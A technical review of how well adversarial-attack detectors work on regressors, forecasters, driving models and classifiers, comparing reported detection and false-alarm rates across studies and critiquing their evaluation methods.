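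On simulated Higgs events with 30 features, this attack changed the classifier's label for 89% of events, averaged over ten runs. Physicists who checked only distributions and correlations would have noticed little wrong. But only about 5% to 8% of the perturbed events both fooled the classifier and got past a neural-network detector trained on clean and perturbed events.

This is possible because features can have relationships that correlations don't capture. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have uncorrelated coordinates, but they are all the same distance from the centre, so a point moved off the circle is easy to spot. The researchers also tried a version of the attack that preserves a measure of nonlinear dependence between pairs of features. With equally small training sets, detectors found this version about as well as the original.

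In the study's simplest test, clean and perturbed events overlap. The data have two features and two classes, a central cluster called signal and a surrounding ring called background. The attack moved many background events into the cluster, among the clean signal events. The detector caught 57% of the perturbed events and flagged 21% of the clean ones. To catch more of the perturbed events in the cluster, it would have had to flag the clean signal events around them too.

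A detector can also fall short of the limit because it was trained on too little data. Detectors trained on only 2,500 perturbed Higgs events and 2,500 clean ones missed considerably more attacks than detectors trained on the full training set.

### How measurement noise hides an attack

Noise hinders detection most where clean features are closely related. Suppose we add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of the two thermometers. The variance of the difference between their readings rises from 0.02 to 0.20, and the best possible accuracy against the attack that pushes them apart falls from 76% to 59%. Against the attack that raises both readings, it stays at about 52%, because the noise is small compared with the normal variation in their sum.

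Simulated data without noise can make a detector look much better than it would be in use. In the simulated 5G network, the arrival time for a user with a direct path matches the distance from the base station almost exactly. An attack that adds 10^-10 seconds to the arrival time increases the implied distance by 3 centimetres, so a detector can separate clean from perturbed records with a cut-off at 1.5 centimetres.

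Now suppose that real arrival times have a random error with a standard deviation of one nanosecond, or 30 centimetres of travel. The same cut-off would catch 52% of the perturbed records and flag 48% of the clean ones. Retraining on noisy data could not help, because a shift of 3 centimetres is only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, which limits any rule based on the mismatch to 52% accuracy. The attack would be detectable only at a much larger ε, so it could do more damage before anyone noticed.

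Developers who have only simulated data can reduce the problem by adding realistic noise and rounding to it before generating the attacks. They still have to guess what realistic noise looks like, and real equipment may have faults or drift that the simulation leaves out.

### From simulated to real clean records

The particle-physics study also tested whether a detector trained on simulated events raises more false alarms on real ones. The protected model was again a classifier, which distinguishes particle jets produced by top-quark pairs from those produced by W-boson pairs. Its 87 input features describe the momentum and direction of the particles in a jet. The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider recorded the real events in 2012.

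At confidence thresholds above 0.8, the false alarm rate averaged roughly 20% across the training runs and was nearly the same for real and simulated events. For this task, the simulation therefore seems to have been a good substitute for real data on average.

However, the results varied more from run to run on the real events than on the simulated ones. An operator normally installs one trained detector, and its false alarm rate on real data could be noticeably above or below the average. Tests on simulated events would understate this variation.

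A test on clean events from the same task also suggests that false alarms depend on the source of the data. The researchers counted how many of ten separately trained detectors flagged each clean event. If each detector flagged a random 5% of events, for instance, only about 1% of events would be flagged by three or more. The researchers repeated this calculation with the detectors' actual error rates and found that significantly more events than expected were flagged by two, three or four of the ten.

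So the false alarms depended partly on the clean events themselves. Some clean events look more like perturbed ones than others do, so a new source of clean data with more such events would produce more false alarms, even with the same detector and threshold.

The researchers recommend comparing the share of events the detector flags in real data with the share it flags in simulated data, and investigating if they differ. For the 5G detectors, the equivalent test would be to run LightGBM on unattacked measurements from a real street and count how many it flags.

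## How have detectors performed on forecasting and driving models?

The 5G detectors classified isolated records from a simulator. Forecasting and driving models receive a stream of inputs, so a detector can compare each input with earlier ones, and the system usually has a recent input to fall back on. Six studies from 2020 to 2026 tested detectors on such models, and most report that their detector caught the large majority of attacks. But only two of the six trained a classifier on perturbed examples, and detectors with high scores sometimes did little to improve the regressor's predictions.

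### Solar power forecasts

In 2021, Santana and colleagues protected two neural networks that forecast a Brazilian solar plant's output from real 15-minute readings. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a window of past output in order and carries a memory from step to step. The other was a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters across the whole window. Without an attack, their RMSEs were 1,370 and 1,388 watts, about 2.5% of the plant's average output.

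The attacker in this study had much of the training data but could not see the forecasting models, so the attacker fitted a logistic regression as a substitute and used it to compute FGSM perturbations with ε between 0.05 and 0.20. The attacker perturbed either random windows, every second window, or runs of three or four windows separated by clean runs of similar length (a "sinusoidal" pattern). The detectors were a one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor, which both used eleven summary features of each window. When a detector flagged a window, the system replaced it with the last window it had accepted.

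F1 averaged close to 0.9. The local outlier factor and the support vector machine both did best on the sinusoidal pattern, scoring 0.96 and 0.93. About half of the windows in that pattern are attacked, so flagging every window would have scored 0.67. At that attack share, the two detectors' scores imply false alarm rates of at most about 9% and 15%, respectively.

In the study's rank tests, the support vector machine ranked higher on F1 and precision, and the local outlier factor ranked higher on recall. The average ranks differ by exactly 1, which with two detectors means that the same one won under every condition. The reported critical distance of 0.57 fits twelve conditions (three patterns at four values of ε). However, the paper also reports that the local outlier factor had the higher F1 at small ε, so the support vector machine can't have won all twelve. Its lead on F1 is therefore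 less certain than the rank test suggests.

Santana and colleagues also correlated detection performance with three factors. The correlation was 0.651 for ε, 0.244 for the choice of detector and 0.016 for the attack pattern. The correlation with ε fits the general rule that larger perturbations are easier to detect. The near-zero correlation with attack pattern is only weak evidence that the pattern doesn't matter, because the three patterns have no natural order and calculating a correlation requires assigning them numbers. The correlation could be zero even if detection were unusually hard for the pattern assigned the middle number. The paper's box plots are better evidence, and they also show no clear difference between the patterns.

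### A high F1 and a poor forecast

The study also measured how much the attacks raised each forecaster's RMSE above its no-attack level, with and without a detector.

| ε | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, support vector machine | LSTM, local outlier factor | TCN, no detector | TCN, support vector machine | TCN, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 78% | 77% | 227% | 50% | 45% |
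| 0.10 | 218% | 56% | 54% | 128% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 369% | 60% | 58% | 711% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 499% | 113% | 57% | 962% | 70% | 22% |

At an ε of 0.15, the local outlier factor cut the TCN's increase from 711% to about 20%. At 0.05, the support vector machine cut the LSTM's increase only from 80.0% to 77.6%, although the detector's F1 was apparently still above 0.8. The LSTM forecast better without an attack, but the TCN did better in every test with a detector. Santana and colleagues suggest that the LSTM depends more on the order of the readings, which replacing a window disrupts.

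At the three larger perturbation sizes (ε), the LSTM's error rose from 218% to 499% above normal without a detector, but stayed 54% to 58% above normal with the local outlier factor. Most of the remaining error probably came from the replacement windows, since error caused mainly by missed attacks should have grown with ε.

The local outlier factor also gave the lower forecast error in all eight comparisons, despite its lower F1 overall. F1 weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, but when ε is large, a missed attack harms the forecast far more than a false alarm does. At ε = 0.20, the whole gap in forecast error would be explained if the support vector machine missed only about 1% to 6% more of the attacks, depending on the forecaster.

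The paper gives no forecast error for a detector running without an attack, so it doesn't show how much false alarms would increase the error on an ordinary day. The attack patterns were also favorable to the fallback. If successive windows are 15 minutes apart, the most recent clean window was never more than about an hour old in the two regular patterns.

### Newer energy forecasters

The two most recent energy studies protect time-series language models, large pre-trained networks that can forecast a new series with little or no further training. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that these models accept inputs of any length. For example, the detector splits a window of 480 hourly readings into two shorter series, one of the odd-numbered readings and one of the even-numbered readings. It then runs the model on each and measures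 the correlation between the two forecasts. The forecasts should be similar if the window is clean. An attacker's perturbation is tuned to the full sequence, so it should affect the two shorter series differently. The detector flags the window if the correlation is too low.

Their main tests covered three forecasters, three datasets and an attack that needs only the forecaster's answers. The detector missed between 0% and 8.7% of perturbed windows and flagged between 0% and 7.2% of clean ones. These tests were small, with roughly 65 to 135 clean windows each, and the 7.2% is five windows out of 69. (The paper uses the abbreviation FAR, which often means false alarm rate, for missed attacks.)

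The false alarm rates averaged 2.3%, about twice the 1.1% the researchers had aimed for, because of how they set the threshold. They used the second-lowest correlation among the clean calibration windows, so only one of those windows fell below it. With 66 windows, that is a rate of 1.5%. But a new clean window is equally likely to land in any of the 67 gaps between and around the 66 sorted values, and two of those gaps are below the threshold, so the expected rate on new windows is 2/67, or 3%.

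Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, trained a detector on labelled examples. The detector computes 100 features from the input window and the forecaster's predictions, and divides them among six small models. Each model outputs its confidence that the window is perturbed, and a seventh, the coordinator, decides whether it is. The researchers trained all seven together by reinforcement learning, with rewards that penalise missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

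The F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 across three datasets, two attacks, two forecasters and two training algorithms. Only one combination of forecaster and algorithm stayed above 0.91 on every dataset and attack. The paper compares these scores with those of the anomaly detection built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, which never exceeded 0.32. This baseline is easy to beat, because flagging every window would probably have scored higher.

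A more useful comparison replaces the reinforcement learning with ordinary classifiers that receive the same inputs:

| Coordinator | Attack recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.1% | 10.8% | 0.875 |
| Random forest | 93.4% | 4.5% | 0.938 |
| XGBoost | 94.3% | 3.8% | 0.946 |
| Supervised neural network | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.951 |
| Best reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 2.2% | 0.965 |

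XGBoost, one of the three classifiers from the 5G study, achieves most of the improvement over a simple majority vote. The best detector still has some practical value over XGBoost because it raises about two fifths fewer false alarms. However, the published figures are not quite consistent. Precision, recall and false alarm rate together determine the share of attacked inputs in the test data, and the published values imply 50% for the majority vote but about 42% for the best detector, although both were supposedly tested on the same data. This may be because the rates are averages over several test sets.

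This system also tries to repair a flagged window instead of replacing it. It filters out rapid fluctuations, with settings chosen to make the result resemble a similar clean window from the same customer. Shi and colleagues measured the remaining damage as the squared difference from the forecast on clean input, divided by the variation of that clean forecast around its own average. A flat line at that average would score 1. In the test with the largest relative improvement, repair cut the score by 89%, from 10.4 to 1.14, which is still worse than the flat line. In another test, repair cut the same forecaster's score by only about half, from 0.83 to 0.42, but the resulting forecast was much more usable.

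### Steering angles and feature squeezing

Work on driving models began with single camera frames. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020), Deng, Zheng and colleagues attacked three networks that predict a steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1, from one image. The networks' RMSEs were between 0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.21 for a model that always predicts straight ahead.

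An attack counted as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3 from the original, about three times the typical error. The researchers chose 0.3 partly because a car that holds such a deviation visibly turns the wrong way. According to *UniAda* (2026), a more recent attack on driving models, this success criterion is still the usual convention for regressors.

They adapted five attacks from image classification:

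- an iterated version of FGSM that pushes towards a chosen target
- an optimiser that searches for a small perturbation for each image
- a universal version of that search, which finds one perturbation for all images
- a generator network trained to produce perturbations for each image
- a universal version of the generator

Every attack except the iterated FGSM succeeded on more than 90% of images when the attacker had full access to the network. The iterated FGSM succeeded on 59%, 32% or 16% of images, depending on the network. Perturbations computed on one network and used against another succeeded about 4% of the time on average.

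Feature squeezing was the detector that worked against all five. It removes fine detail from the image, runs the regressor on the original and squeezed images, and compares the two predictions. Deng and colleagues used two kinds of squeezing. The first reduces the colour depth to 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels instead of 256 if it applies to each colour channel. A clean pixel value of 100 and a perturbed value of 103 would then both become 102, removing the perturbation. The second replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block. The detector flags the input if either squeezed image changes the prediction by more than a threshold T.

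This comparison uses class probabilities for a classifier and the predictions themselves for a regressor, so a regressor's T is the largest change in prediction that the detector allows. Suppose an attack moves the predicted steering angle from 0.00 to 0.35 and squeezing brings it back to 0.20. With a T of 0.05, the detector flags the input because the predictions differ by 0.15, even though squeezing has undone less than half of the attack. If squeezing only brings the prediction back to 0.32, the difference is 0.03 and the detector misses the attack.

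The results depended heavily on T. At a T of 0.01, feature squeezing caught almost all attacks but also flagged 40% of clean images. At 0.05, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images, and recall fell quickly at higher values. The paper's introduction combines the two settings, giving a recall above 78% with false alarms of up to 40%, which makes the method look worse than it was at either. Still, if 1% of frames were perturbed, only about 14% of the alerts at a T of 0.05 would be correct.

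Some of the missed attacks may have been harmless. The paper doesn't say whether recall was calculated only on successful attacks. If it was calculated on all perturbed images, it includes many from the iterated FGSM that barely changed the prediction, and those are hard to detect with a detector that compares predictions.

Deng and colleagues also tried to detect attacks from the load on the car's graphics processor. The iterated FGSM and the per-image optimiser raised its utilisation by 17 to 36 percentage points, but the universal perturbations added at most 1 point, because the attacker computes them in advance. This detection method only works if the attacker's program runs on the car's hardware.

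### Evidence from several frames

A detector with a false alarm rate of 5% per frame would raise one false alarm per second, on average, if the camera takes 20 frames per second. A car can't brake or hand over control that often, so a practical detector has to combine evidence from several frames.

One simple rule is to raise an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. Suppose a detector flags 78% of attacked frames and 5% of clean ones, independently from frame to frame. The chance that three given clean frames are all flagged is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. A clean drive of 140 frames would therefore end without an alarm about 98% of the time. During a continuous attack, the detector would take about five frames on average, or a quarter of a second, to flag three in a row. But real frames aren't independent, because consecutive images are nearly the same, so a shadow that triggers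 one false alarm will probably trigger several.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents a more refined version for an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. The regressor estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, with an average error of 0.40 metres on test images. The attack uses FGSM with an ε of 0.02 to push the estimate towards 100 metres. In the episode the paper describes in detail, the estimate became almost 20 metres too long and the car crashed.

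The detector checks whether the image and the predicted distance agree. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. In this version, the compressed numbers also depend on the predicted distance. If an attack makes a nearby car seem far away, the network reconstructs an image with a distant car, which differs greatly from the real input.

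The researchers used conformal prediction to turn the reconstruction error into a score. They computed the errors for a set of clean calibration images that the network had not trained on. A new image's p-value is the share of calibration images with an error at least as large as its own, so 5 out of 500 gives a p-value of 0.01. If the new image is clean, its p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

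The network can produce many slightly different reconstructions of the same image, so each frame gives N p-values, from p₁ to p_N. The detector combines them into

M = ∫₀¹ (e·p₁^(e−1)) × … × (e·p_N^(e−1)) de

which is large only if many p-values are small. Five p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.3, while five of 0.01 give about 8,000.

Finally, the detector keeps a running total S of the evidence. Each frame adds the logarithm of M minus an allowance δ, and S never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose δ and τ are both 6 and S starts at zero. A frame with five p-values of 0.5 adds −1.2 − 6 = −7.2, so S stays at zero. A frame with five p-values of 0.01 adds 9.0 − 6 = 3.0, so S passes the threshold after three such frames. A higher δ or τ reduces false alarms but delays detection.

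Cai and colleagues tested six combinations of the parameters N, δ and τ on 100 clean and 100 attacked episodes. None of them produced a false alarm or missed an attack, and average detection delays ranged from 1 to 9 frames (0.05 to 0.45 seconds). At 95 km/h, the car travels 1.3 metres in one frame and 12 metres in nine. The braking system aims to stop 1 to 3 metres from the obstacle, so the longest delay could use up that margin if the car doesn't brake properly in the meantime.

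The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The 100 clean episodes lasted about seven seconds each, or roughly 12 minutes of driving in total, so the true rate could still be around 15 per hour. All the clean images also came from the same simulator as the training data.

The p-values also don't fully meet the theory's assumptions. If they were independent and evenly spread for clean images, M would average 1 and its logarithm would average below zero, so a small allowance would probably have been enough. The researchers used allowances of 6 to 20, which suggests that some clean frames scored far higher. This is probably because all N reconstructions come from one image, so an unusual clean image gives N small p-values at once.

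More reconstructions also take longer. With N set to 20, the detector took about 76 milliseconds per frame on the hardware of the time, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The paper describes the method as fast enough for real-time use, which is true when N is 5 or 10.

### End-to-end driving in 2026

The networks that Deng and colleagues attacked in 2020 predicted only a steering angle from one image. Current end-to-end systems combine several cameras with other sensors and control steering, throttle and brakes. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA and trained a detector to protect them.

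They used three attacks on the cameras. Sound waves disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference adds coloured strips, and a digital attack inserts faint patterns that object detectors mistake for objects. A person could see the distortions from the first two, so detecting them is a somewhat different task from detecting an FGSM perturbation.

The detector takes images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. The cameras' fields of view overlap, so one part of the network checks whether their images are consistent. Another part checks whether the scene changes plausibly between the two moments. The detector then labels the input as clean or as one of the three attacks. The researchers trained it on 11,210 pairs of moments from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another.

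Its accuracy was 100%. To compare it with the baselines, the four labels have to be reduced to clean or attacked:

| Detector | Attack recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AD² | 100% | 0% |
| CyberDet, a trained neural network | 98.9% | 2.5% |
| A measure of image sharpness | 41% | 10% |
| Kernel PCA, an anomaly detector | 100% | 99% |

The kernel PCA baseline had a four-class accuracy of 40%, but it labelled almost every clean image as electromagnetic interference. The sharpness measure detected every blurred image but none of the digital attacks.

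The perfect score covers 1,780 clean test pairs, all from one simulated route, so the true false alarm rate could still be about 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds, compared with one every two seconds at CyberDet's 2.5%. Unlike Cai and colleagues, Sahu and colleagues did not add up evidence over a longer period. Because their detector's error rate is low, a rule such as requiring three flags in a row before raising an alarm would be very effective if the errors are scattered.

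They also measured the attacks by their effect on driving. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every collision or other violation. Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 when the attack blurred every frame, and to 36 when it blurred every eleventh. But Interfuser's score rose from 74 to 100 under continuous interference of medium strength, because without an attack it had driven so cautiously that it ran out of time. They seem to have run each setting only once, although chance events in the simulated traffic can change the score a lot.

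An error in the model's prediction may not change how the car steers. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) placed adversarial patches on simulated roads and shifted the direction that a driving model predicted, but in some places the steering command did not change, because rules based on GPS overrode the prediction. An attack that is successful by the 0.3 convention may therefore have no effect on the car. None of the driving studies let the car respond to its detector's alarms, so they don't show how many crashes a detector would prevent.

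### Can these results be ranked?

The six studies used different kinds of detectors and counted different things.

| Study | Detector | What it judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santana and colleagues | One-class, trained on clean data | Window of 15-minute readings | Average F1 near 0.9 |
| Deng and colleagues | Thresholded difference between predictions | Camera frame | 78% recall, 5% false alarms |
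| Cai and colleagues | Thresholded score, network trained on clean data | Episode of about 7 seconds | No errors in 200 episodes |
| Ma and colleagues | Thresholded agreement between forecasts | Window of 168 to 720 readings | 0–8.7% missed, 0–7.2% false alarms |
| Sahu and colleagues | Classifier trained on known attacks | Pair of successive moments | No errors in 4,450 pairs |
| Shi and colleagues | Classifier trained on known attacks | Window of electricity demand | F1 of 0.78 to 1.00 |

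A detector's false-alarm rate can change greatly depending on whether it is measured per frame or per episode. If a detector flags 5% of clean frames independently, and any flag counts as an alarm, it raises a false alarm in 99.9% of clean 140-frame episodes. Feature squeezing would then look useless next to the autoencoder, though a different rule for combining the per-frame results might make it competitive.

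The two trained classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from the same attacks used to test them. The thresholded scores and the one-class detectors had no perturbed training examples, although Santana and colleagues used attacked data to choose their settings.

The two recent energy studies come closest to a direct comparison. Both tested the TimesFM and TimeLLM forecasters against the same query-based attack, probably on the same demand data from northern Illinois. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed windows, Ma and colleagues' error rates correspond to an F1 of about 0.98 for either forecaster. Shi and colleagues report 0.94 for TimesFM and 0.99 for TimeLLM with their better training algorithm. Which detector scores higher therefore depends on the forecaster. Ma and colleagues also had only about 100 windows of each kind in these tests, while Shi and colleagues had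 9,058 samples.

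## Does a detector still work on attacks it was not trained on?

The trained detectors for driving and electricity forecasting were tested on the same kinds of attack they were trained on, but a real attacker may use a different kind. Detectors often still work when the new attack resembles one from training. When it doesn't, recall can fall from almost 90% to below 5%.

A detector can be tested on attacks that use the same method as in training but a different perturbation size (ε), attacks that use a different method, and attacks adapted to the detector itself. Good results on the first two are weak evidence that it will catch the third, because in those tests the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection.

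### Why a trained detector misses unfamiliar perturbations

A supervised detector learns a boundary between clean records and the particular perturbed records in its training data. Suppose it computes a normally distributed score that averages 0 for clean records, with a standard deviation of 1, and the training attack raises the score by 4. With equal numbers of each, the best threshold is 2. If the rise is proportional to ε, the detector performs as follows on other perturbation sizes:

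| ε in use, relative to training | Attack recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Double | nearly 100% | 2.3% |
| The same | 98% | 2.3% |
| Half | 50% | 2.3% |
| A quarter | 16% | 2.3% |

If the score captures everything useful in the record, no detector could catch more than half of the half-sized attacks at this false alarm rate. In that case, this limit causes the drop, and training on smaller perturbations would only help the developer choose a different threshold.

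In other cases, a detector misses attacks because of how it was trained. For example, a detector trained on the noise-free 5G data might flag any record whose arrival time and distance disagree by more than 1.5 centimetres, half the mismatch that the training attack creates. It would then miss every perturbation a tenth as large as the training attack, even though a lower cut-off would catch them all, because clean records have no mismatch. If the regressor is linear, the smaller attack also moves the prediction only a tenth as far.

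A different attack method can move the features in a different direction, and the detector may then miss it. For example, a detector for the two thermometers whose readings have a correlation of 0.99 might be trained on an attack that raises the first reading by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. At best, it catches 76% of these attacks and wrongly flags 24% of unperturbed records. If the attacker instead lowers the first reading and raises the second by the same amounts, the same detector catches only about 2% of the attacks, while flagging 24% of records at random would catch about 24%.

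With a regressor, an attacker can cause this reversal just by aiming for a prediction that is too low instead of too high. The 5G attack always raised the predicted path loss, probably by pushing received power below zero. An attack in the opposite direction would raise received power, so the negative values would disappear. A detector that relied on them could miss the attack completely.

### Known and new attacks on image classifiers

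In 2017, Metzen and colleagues attached an early supervised detector to an image classifier. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) write in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data through Nonuniform Impact on Network Layers* that the detector did well on attacks from its training data but failed on others.

The size of the drop varies a lot. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the AUC of several image detectors with and without the test attack in the training data. Two of these detectors, LID and LNG, need perturbed examples. LID measures how densely other examples surround an image in the classifier's activations, and LNG builds a graph of similar examples.

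| Detector and images | Attack | AUC, attack in training | AUC, attack not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| LNG, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| LID, ImageNet | FGSM | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| LID, ImageNet | PGD | 0.98 | 0.53 |

LID detects PGD almost perfectly when it has trained on PGD, but is little better than guessing otherwise. Testing only on FGSM would have made both detectors appear to generalize fairly well to new attacks.

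### Diagnostic attributes on 22 tabular datasets

A detector might generalise better if it used the protected model's behaviour around a record rather than the record's values. Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues tested this idea on 22 datasets in *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* (2025). They attacked four types of classifier (logistic regression, a support vector machine, XGBoost and a small neural network), so the study offers only indirect evidence about regressors.

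The method starts with a surrogate, a second model that imitates the protected one on unattacked data. The surrogate consists of 2,500 "approximation reducts", small sets of features that are nearly enough to determine the protected model's decision. Two records are neighbours if they match on every feature in at least one reduct. For example, if income and credit score form a reduct, a loan applicant's neighbours include everyone with the same income and credit score, whatever their age.

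The researchers then calculate eight diagnostic attributes from the neighbours and the surrogate's predictions, including the number of neighbours, the surrogate's uncertainty, and the share of neighbours whose true label matches the protected model's prediction. A random forest or XGBoost classifier uses these attributes to detect attacks. One extracted rule signals an attack when uncertainty is below 0.23 and fewer than 35% of the neighbours have the predicted label, meaning that the prediction is confident but does not match the labels of most similar cases.

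The experiments used seven attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, HopSkipJump, ZOO, PermuteAttack and random noise. One test left each attack out of training in turn, and others left out a dataset or a type of protected model. The main result is a balanced accuracy of at least 0.94, with 2% to 10% of attacks missed. The results for the XGBoost detector are below. Its false alarm rates are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and recall, because the paper does not give them.

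| Left out of training | Balanced accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms | False alarms without the model's accuracy as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the data | 0.94 | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| One dataset | 0.96 | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| One type of model | 0.96 | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| One attack | 0.97 | 8% | unknown | unknown |

The last column matters because the detector's most important input was the protected model's balanced accuracy, which fell by a median of about 0.7 under attack. An operator can't calculate this without the true labels. When the researchers repeated the tests without this input, the detector still caught most attacks, but false alarms rose to about 13% on new datasets and models, and to about 25% for the random forest on new datasets. Two of the remaining attributes also require the record's true label, so even these results may be better than a live system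 could achieve.

The test on new attacks probably included no clean data. Precision was 1.00 in every run, so there were no false alarms. If the test had included clean data, a recall of 97% would therefore give a balanced accuracy of 98.5%, not the reported 97%. The figures fit a test in which every example was attacked, where precision is always 1 and balanced accuracy equals recall. The 97% recall also conflicts with the same table, which lists 8% of attacks as missed.

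Some of the left-out attacks were also similar to attacks the detector was trained on. BIM and PGD both repeat small FGSM steps, and when Wawrowski and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which attack had been used, it often confused the two. Leaving out BIM while keeping PGD is therefore a fairly easy test. Leaving out all the FGSM-based attacks at once would be a harder one.

The detector also seems to classify whole datasets instead of single records, since its inputs are attributes aggregated over a dataset. If each combination of dataset, model and attack provides one example, there are only 88 clean examples, and seven eighths of all examples are attacked. Flagging every example as attacked would then give an F1 of 0.93, compared with the published 0.97 to 0.98. Such a detector could warn an operator that an attack is under way, but it couldn't identify which records to withhold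 from a regressor.

The same caution applies to the test with other values of ε. The researchers varied ε for FGSM between 0 and 0.2 and reported balanced accuracies of 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the classifier and its inputs. Each figure covers the whole range, so the average could hide a failure at the smallest values.

A version for regressors would have to measure how far the prediction is from the neighbours' values, instead of checking whether labels match. If the regressor predicts a path loss of 118 decibels and the neighbours' measured values average 105 with a standard deviation of 5, the prediction is 2.6 standard deviations too high, which would be suspicious. But an attack that shifted the prediction by 3.6 decibels, as in the 5G study, would move it by less than one standard deviation and be easy to miss.

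### New attacks and new kinds of image

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* measures the effect of a new attack separately from the effect of new clean data, using models that handle images and text. Its main detector converts a layer's activations into 32,768 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. It finds the 256 features that respond more to attacked images than to clean ones, and flags an image if too many of them are active. A simpler "dense" baseline compares the activations directly with the averages for clean and attacked images.

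The researchers trained detectors on an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on newer ones. The table gives their recall against one of these, M-Attack, on a set of everyday photographs.

| Detector | Trained on M-Attack | Trained on SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 87% | 4% |
| Sparse features, one layer | 95% | 35% |
| PIP | 87% | 71% |
| Dense, three layers | 100% | 100% |
| Sparse features, three layers | 100% | 99% |

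The single-layer detectors missed most of the attacks but raised few false alarms, so an operator would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Combining three layers solved the problem. The researchers suggest that attacks shift the deeper layers in different ways but leave similar fine textures in the early ones.

However, the researchers chose the three layers from nine candidates in a preliminary experiment with FOA-Attack, one of the two attacks the detectors were not trained on. The other, M-Attack, activates nearly the same features as FOA-Attack in the earliest layer. The three-layer detectors might do worse against an attack that had no part in choosing the layers. The test sets are also small.

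New kinds of images caused different errors. When the researchers trained on one image collection and tested on another, the three-layer dense detector still caught nearly every attack, but its average precision fell from 98% to 71%. When it was trained on medical images and tested on everyday photographs, it flagged about 77% of the clean images as attacks. The three-layer sparse detector did better, with an average precision of 93% and recall of 96%. PIP kept its precision, but its recall fell from 92% to 70%.

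New attacks mostly led to missed detections, while new clean data often led to false alarms, as in the tabular study. A developer needs to test both. For a solar forecaster, the first test could use a new attack method during familiar weather, and the second a familiar attack in a season missing from the training data.

### The case for training on clean data only

If detectors fail on new attacks because they have learned particular ones, one option is to train them without any attacks. One-class detectors do this, and Mumcu and Yilmaz apply the idea to neural networks. They reason that every attack makes a small change to the input that is meant to cause a large change in the output, so it should disturb the late layers more than the early ones.

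One detector is a small regression network that learns from clean data to predict a late layer's activations from those of a few early layers. The detection score is the prediction error, which is large when an attack changes the late layer much more than the early ones. Across seven attacks and six image classifiers, the AUC averaged 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, and the lowest for any combination was 0.85. With PGD, the AUC was about the same at every ε from 4 to 128.

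Speech recognition is closer to regression because its errors vary in degree. In one test, the detector picked up the perturbation in an attacked recording even though fewer of its words were transcribed wrongly than in a clean recording (40% against 50%). The attacked recording's detection score was over ten times as high (1.6 against 0.13).

Both layer-based detectors from 2025 support the case for training on clean data. Yun and colleagues' detector also trains only on clean images. It checks whether earlier layers can be rebuilt from the last one and how stable the output is when the image changes slightly. Against PGD on ImageNet, it reached an AUC of 0.9999, whereas LID fell to 0.53 when it had not been trained on PGD. Training on the attack being tested can still help, however. Against FGSM on ImageNet, LID and LNG scored above 0.99 after training on FGSM, compared with 0.976 for the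 clean-only detector.

A detector trained without attack examples doesn't necessarily generalize. Feature squeezing also needs none, yet in Mumcu and Yilmaz's tests its AUC ranged from 0.99 with one classifier to 0.01 with another, both on CIFAR-100. An AUC of 0.01 means that the detector almost always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The sharpness measure's results in the driving tests were similarly uneven.

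Mumcu and Yilmaz's high AUCs also come from a favourable test, which counted only attacked images that the classifier got wrong and clean images that it got right. They also compared several ways of choosing layers before settling on one, so attacks still influenced the design.

Clean-only detectors still depend on the clean data staying the same. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false alarms and measured 5.6% on new images of the same kind. After severe but harmless changes to the images, the detector could flag far too many clean ones. Resetting the threshold on clean images of the new kind brought the rate to between 4.5% and 5.4%, but an operator can only do this with new data known to be clean.

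Like other detectors that read activations, both need a protected model with hidden layers, such as a neural network that predicts steering angles.

### Counting only the attacks that get through

Several published trained detectors have failed against attackers who knew about them. Wawrowski and colleagues did not test against such an attacker, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's test, the average AUC fell to 0.80.

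An adaptive attacker tries both to cause an error and to avoid being flagged, so measuring only one of these can mislead. Suppose one attack causes errors on 95% of inputs, and the detector flags 90% of those. A second attack causes errors on only 40% of inputs, and the detector flags half of those. The first causes undetected errors on 9.5% of inputs and the second on 20%, so the second is more dangerous despite causing fewer errors overall.

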